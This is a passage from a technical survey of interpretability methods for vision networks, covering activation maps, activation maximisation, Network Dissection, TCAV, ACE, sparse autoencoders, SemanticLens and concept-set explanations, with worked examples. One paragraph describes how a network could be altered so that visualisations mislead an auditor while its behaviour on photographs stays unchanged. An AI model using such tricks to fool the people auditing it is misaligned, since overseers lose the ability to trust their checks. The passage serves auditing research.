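| Pair | Distance from pixel values | Distance from contributions |
|---|---|---|
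| A and B | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| A and C | 1.31 | 0.05 |

A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C, even though the photographs and the plotting method are the same.

Researchers have plotted activations with several methods. *Coloring the Black Box* (2019) recorded the hidden activations of classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used an autoencoder to reduce them to two dimensions. The categories moved further apart as training progressed, and misclassified images tended to have unusual activations. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) plotted the features from every layer of a network that identifies cell types, to find where in the network the types separate. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) plotted the last hidden layer of a classifier that distinguishes real astronomical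 events from artefacts in telescope images. The paper presented the plot as a probe of the overall representation, not a full account of the network's internal computations.

GP-LVM can also take activations as input, and its shading would show where the map of those activations is uncertain. But reducing activations to two dimensions discards even more information than reducing small images does. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) examined one layer of GoogLeNet that produces 19 × 19 × 528 (about 190,000) activations for each photograph. The paper questions whether a reduced view can represent that space reliably, and suggests showing more principal components in linked plots or studying smaller networks.

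An accurate map of a layer does not show how the network uses that layer. Two groups of images may be far apart on the map because of a difference that later layers do not use. To check, researchers can change the activations along the direction that separates the groups and see whether the prediction changes.

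## Internal features of deep networks: what units and directions respond to

A map of a layer's activations shows which images the network represents alike, but not what the layer responds to. Researchers study this by examining single units, or directions that combine several units, and looking for what raises their activation across many images. The result is usually a label, such as "wheel". Some researchers also alter the unit or direction to check whether this changes the network's output.

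### Optimising an image to excite a unit

Activation maximisation creates an image that strongly excites a chosen unit. Starting from random noise, software calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. The aim is to find

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Simonyan and colleagues used this method on category scores in the same 2013 paper as their gradient maps, with the squared length of the image as the penalty.

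For a unit that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, brighter pixels always raise the activation, so there is no best image without a penalty. With Simonyan and colleagues' penalty and λ = 0.5, the best image is (3, 4), which is a copy of the weights. The method therefore shows no more about a linear unit than a display of its weights does, but it also works for units deep in a network, which have no template of weights to display.

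The penalty strongly affects the picture. If it is too weak, the picture is often a fine-grained pattern that activates the unit but that people can't interpret. Fel's method, MACO, keeps the strength of coarse and fine patterns at levels typical of photographs and optimises only their arrangement.

A single generated image can also miss some of what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of a cat signal and a car signal. If the cat signal is slightly stronger at the start, each adjustment to the image strengthens only the cat signal. Researchers therefore often generate several images and optimise them to differ from one another as well as to activate the unit.

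Geirhos and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2023. They showed that someone could alter a network so that the generated images are misleading, while its behaviour on ordinary photographs stays almost the same. For example, suppose a unit computes

a(x) = n(x) · dog(x) + (1 − n(x)) · flower(x)

where n(x) is 1 for natural photographs and 0 for anything else. The unit detects dogs in every photograph, but optimisation that starts from noise will probably produce a flower.

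An auditor who doesn't trust a network's developer has to take this possibility seriously. Most networks contain no such trick, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process generated images differently from natural ones, so the generated images may not predict how a unit responds to photographs. Researchers can treat a generated image as a hypothesis and test it, as they did for InceptionV1's curve detectors using drawn curves and hand-labelled photographs.

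### Matching units to labelled regions

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses photographs in which people have already marked objects, parts, materials and colours. It labels a unit in four steps:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every photograph.
2. Set a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the activation grids to the size of the photographs and mark the pixels above the threshold.
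4. Compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that people labelled as showing a concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose the unit is active on 40 pixels, the concept covers 50, and they share 18. Together they cover 40 + 50 − 18 = 72 pixels, so the score is 18/72 = 0.25. The unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since the score in the example is about six times as high even though 22 of the unit's 40 active pixels lie outside the concept.

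The score can also rank units oddly. A unit active on only ten pixels, all inside the concept, scores 10/50 = 0.2, which is lower than the first unit's score, even though it never responds to anything else. A unit that covers all 50 pixels of cats and all 50 pixels of cars scores 0.5 for each, so by this score it is a better cat detector than either of the other two units.

Network Dissection can only assign labels from its list. Because it leaves the network unchanged, it also can't show whether a unit with a perfect score for "wheel" influences any prediction.

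### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, connects a concept to a prediction. The user collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and some random images. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer, and its weights give a direction v, the concept activation vector. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector for an image and h is the rest of the network's calculation of the "zebra" score, the sensitivity to stripes is

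S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the percentage of zebra images for which S(x) is positive, meaning that a small step towards "stripes" would raise the "zebra" score.

TCAV counts only the signs of the effects, not their sizes. If S(x) is 0.1 for three images and −2 for a fourth, the TCAV score is 75%, although the average effect is negative. If the layer feeds directly into a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0% or 100%.

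The direction v may also be misleading, as the weights were in the signal lamp example. TCAV uses a gradient, which predicts the effect of a very small change without making one, so it doesn't show whether removing the stripes would change the answer.

### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, proposed a way to find concepts automatically, called ACE:

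1. Cut 50 photographs of one category into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations and discard outliers.
4. Use the groups as concepts and calculate a TCAV score for each.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" applied ACE to the Inception-V3 network and 100 ImageNet categories. When 30 people picked the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. ACE's concepts were harder to name. On average, 56% of participants described a concept with the most common word or a synonym.

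Ghorbani and colleagues then removed the five most important concepts from the photographs, and the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. This test has the same weakness as occlusion, since the altered photographs look strange. In another test, they pasted segments from a category's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 categories, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, although guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time. This result is harder to attribute to the images' strangeness, which might well lower the score for the correct category but is unlikely to raise it so consistently.

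The players' jerseys were the most important concept for basketball, ahead of the ball. The researchers found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked.

### Sparse autoencoders

According to Fel, methods such as ACE first extract concepts, a form of dictionary learning, and then estimate each concept's importance with what amounts to an attribution method. Dictionary learning describes every activation vector using a shared list of learned directions. ACE assigns each segment to one group, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can combine several directions but is trained to use few.

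An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector v into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec z + b

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions. There are usually many more of them than units in the layer, because a network may represent more concepts than it has units. In the basic version, training minimises

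‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ zₖ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second favours codes with few active features.

Suppose the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and the activation vector is (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild it as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The feature strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. But the penalty also shrinks that feature's strength. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at 4.5 instead of 5. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K strongest features. Matryoshka SAEs must also rebuild the vector from just the first part of the feature list, which encourages the early features to capture broad concepts.

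Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the image half of CLIP. They measured whether a feature responds to one kind of thing with a monosemanticity score:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summing over all pairs of different images

Here aₙ is the feature's activation for image n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate network. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. That would give any rarely active feature a score near zero, so the reported scores, which go up to 1.00, fit only the weighted average that its text describes.)

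At CLIP's output, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best feature scored 0.82 in a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of features and 1.00 in one with 64 times as many. The equal-size comparison is fairer because the larger SAE had more chances to produce a high maximum. About 90% of the features in the equal-size SAE also scored higher than the original units.

However, the measure favours sparse features. Suppose ten of 1,000 images look alike and excite a feature fully, and the other 990 are unrelated to them and to each other. If the feature is at its minimum for all 990, its score is 1. If it is at its minimum for only one of them and halfway between its minimum and maximum for the rest, its score is about 0.0004, even though the same ten images excite it most. This may explain part of the gap between SAE features and original units, because an SAE feature is at its minimum of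 zero for most images, while an original unit's usual activation may be well above its minimum.

Pach and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of 16 highly activating images looked more focused on a single thing. Over 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time, rising to 93.5% when the two scores were furthest apart.

SAEs with more focused features reproduced less of CLIP's activations. An SAE limited to one active feature reproduced only 31% of the variance, while one with 50 reproduced 75%. The researchers chose 20, which left about a third of the variance unexplained, and the network may use some of it.

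Another objection to SAEs is that two training runs can produce different dictionaries. Suppose a layer represents red cars, blue cars, red balls and blue balls by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. One SAE might learn "red", "blue", "car" and "ball", and another might learn a feature for each of the four combinations. If two features may be active at once, both SAEs rebuild every vector perfectly, so the random starting values could decide which one training finds. Archetypal SAEs reduce this variation by building each direction from a mixture of real activation vectors. An unstable dictionary is a poor basis for counting a network's concepts, but it can still support a claim about one feature if changing that feature has the predicted effect.

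### Changing a feature's strength

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a feature may have no effect on the output even if its top images all show parrots. To test for an effect, researchers can set the feature to a chosen value, decode the altered code and run the rest of the network on the result.

Pach and colleagues did this in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process the images. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they strengthened a feature for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. Setting the features for knives and laptops to negative values removed those objects from descriptions of photographs that contained them, while the descriptions of other objects remained correct.

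They also measured the effect across 1,000 features, setting one at a time to 100 and asking LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. The average similarity between the word and the images that most strongly activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, correct pairs of images and category names scored 0.283, and random pairs scored 0.185. These results show that the features can control the output, but they are weaker evidence about what the model does normally, because a strength of 100 may be far above anything a photograph produces.

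Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that only 10–15% of CLIP's units and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were steerable by their measures. Because an SAE has many more features than the layer has units, it still provided thousands more steerable ones. Suppressing selected features to remove misleading cues improved results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on Waterbirds, in which the background can mislead a model about the type of bird. It also made CLIP less vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which written words in an image mislead the model. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

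### Whether automatic labels are right

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic way to label them. A captioning model describes each cell of a four-by-four grid laid over an image. A language model receives the captions and feature strengths for five images that activate the feature, and proposes a label. It then uses the label to predict the feature's strength in each cell of ten other images, five that activate the feature and five chosen at random. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

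The score depends on what the images show, because shuffling the captions reduced it from 0.35 to about zero. Its correlation with scores from human participants was 0.62, but this figure comes from 14 images and two features, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of SAE on three vision networks and three datasets. The table shows the results for DINOv2, a vision transformer, on 100 ImageNet categories. Matching pursuit, the third type, adds features one at a time, each explaining what the previous ones did not.

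| Type of SAE | Features active | Variance reproduced | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 50% | 93% | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 92% | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 98% | 0.001 | 0.43 |

Different SAEs score best on the two measures. Across all the combinations, the measures did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with sparsity or reconstruction quality. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to show that features are interpretable.

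Some of the disagreement may come from how the monosemanticity score is calculated. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, sparser SAEs have lower scores, which is the pattern that Pach and colleagues' printed formula would tend to produce. The first SAE in the table is also hardly sparse, with half its features active at once.

A label can get a high autointerpretability score and still be wrong. If a feature responds only to hummingbirds, the label "bird" will correctly predict high values for the images that activate it and zero for random images without birds. Only images of other birds would reveal the mistake. A low score is also ambiguous, because the captions may have left out the detail that matters.

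Images with known content would provide a firmer test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that synthetic scenes lack the visual richness of photographs. Researchers made a more realistic dataset by swapping individual features of birds, but they designed it for concept bottleneck models, not sparse autoencoders.

Chiaburu and colleagues labelled features but did not change them, so their results don't show which features affect the networks' outputs.

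### Searching and auditing a network with SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to label another network's units. For each unit, SemanticLens takes about 30 real images that strongly activate it, crops them to the relevant part with concept relevance propagation, and averages their CLIP vectors. CLIP also turns text into vectors, so a user can search for units by typing a word such as "watermark". To label a unit, SemanticLens finds the text whose vector is most similar to the average, after subtracting the similarity to an empty text.

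Averaging can produce a wrong label for a unit with several meanings. Suppose two images of cats have the vector (1, 0) and two of cars have the vector (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to any concept that lies between cats and cars than to either of them. SemanticLens's clarity score can expose such cases. It is the average similarity over all pairs of examples, which is only 0.33 here because four of the six pairs have a similarity of zero.

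Dreyer and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The units it used to recognise an ox included some that responded to fur and horns, but also some that responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people. To test whether the last three cues mattered, the researchers generated images that contained them but no ox. One cue alone had little effect, since real photographs of oxen almost always got higher ox scores. When all three appeared, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the images. In an audit of 26 other categories, the network relied partly on background or misleading cues for every one.

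They also changed units directly in a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. Using the labels, they found units for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, artefacts that should not affect the diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they retrained the network after deleting affected images and pasting artefacts onto others at random. Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on images without artefacts, for melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%. But after the units were removed, adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on the other skin conditions by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. The red tint evidently also affected units that the labels had missed, perhaps because those units had several meanings.

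Dreyer and colleagues also compared networks and found that more extensive training gave clearer units, and that narrow networks had more units with several meanings. Vision transformers scored lower for clarity than ResNets. In studies with more than 218 participants, the correlation between the interpretability measures and human judgements was above 0.74.

This seems to conflict with a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that larger models were no easier for people to interpret. Their participants saw images that excited a unit strongly or weakly, then had to predict which of two new images would excite it more. That is harder than judging whether examples look alike. If all the images that excite a unit show dogs, its clarity is high, but people may not be able to tell which dogs will excite it most. The results partly agree, because Dreyer and colleagues' transformers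 were less clear than older designs, so size alone evidently does not make a network's units interpretable.

### Erasing sets of concepts

Like occlusion, erasing one concept at a time can miss evidence when other evidence is enough to produce the same prediction. Suppose a network classifies an image as "ship" if it detects the sea, or if it detects both a hull and a mast. If a photograph shows all three, erasing any one of them leaves the classification unchanged.

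In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough to preserve the answer when other concepts are erased, in the example {sea} or {hull, mast}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the answer, here {sea, hull} or {sea, mast}. Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, because otherwise erasing it would leave an abductive set intact and the answer would not change. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this fact to find both kinds together.

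By the strict definition, an abductive set must preserve the answer whichever of the other concepts remain. With 300 concepts, nobody could test all the combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring a concept never turns the original answer into a different one, so they need to test only the case in which all the others are gone. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail. Suppose the ship score is

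2 · sea − 1.5 · runway + 1.5 · hull

and the network answers "ship" if the score is at least 1. With all three concepts present, or with the sea alone, the score is 2. The shortcut would accept {sea} as sufficient, but with the sea and the runway the score is only 0.5.

The concept directions come from CLIP's text encoder. For other networks, a learned linear function translates activations into CLIP's space, and another translates them back after the erasure. The researchers compared three ways to erase a concept. Their own method sets the erased concept's score to zero while preserving the other concepts' scores. For example, the activation vector (3, 4) has a score of 3 on the direction (1, 0) and 5 on (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first score to zero and keeping the second at 5 gives (0, 6.25). The second coordinate rises from 4 to 6.25 because the two directions overlap, so erasing one concept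 can push the activations to values that real images may never produce.

The experiments covered CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on everyday photographs and satellite images. The method often found hundreds of explanations per photograph, and the number varied widely with the procedure. For car images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search found about 43 abductive sets per image and another found about 548. Yet in the four cases that the researchers examined most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more images than larger sets did.

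Some of the common explanations were strange. For satellite images that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, they included "fairy" and "coal". For images of water that it misclassified as forest, one was the combination of "smoke", "rat" and "duck". These directions do affect the model, since erasing them changed the answer or keeping them preserved it. But their names come from the text encoder, and CLIP probably does not detect fairies in these images. The direction for "fairy" may overlap with one for a colour or texture that crops do have. For networks other than CLIP, strange explanations may also come from errors in translating activations to and from CLIP's space. Canizales and colleagues suggest that these errors may explain why VGG-19 had the least plausible explanations.
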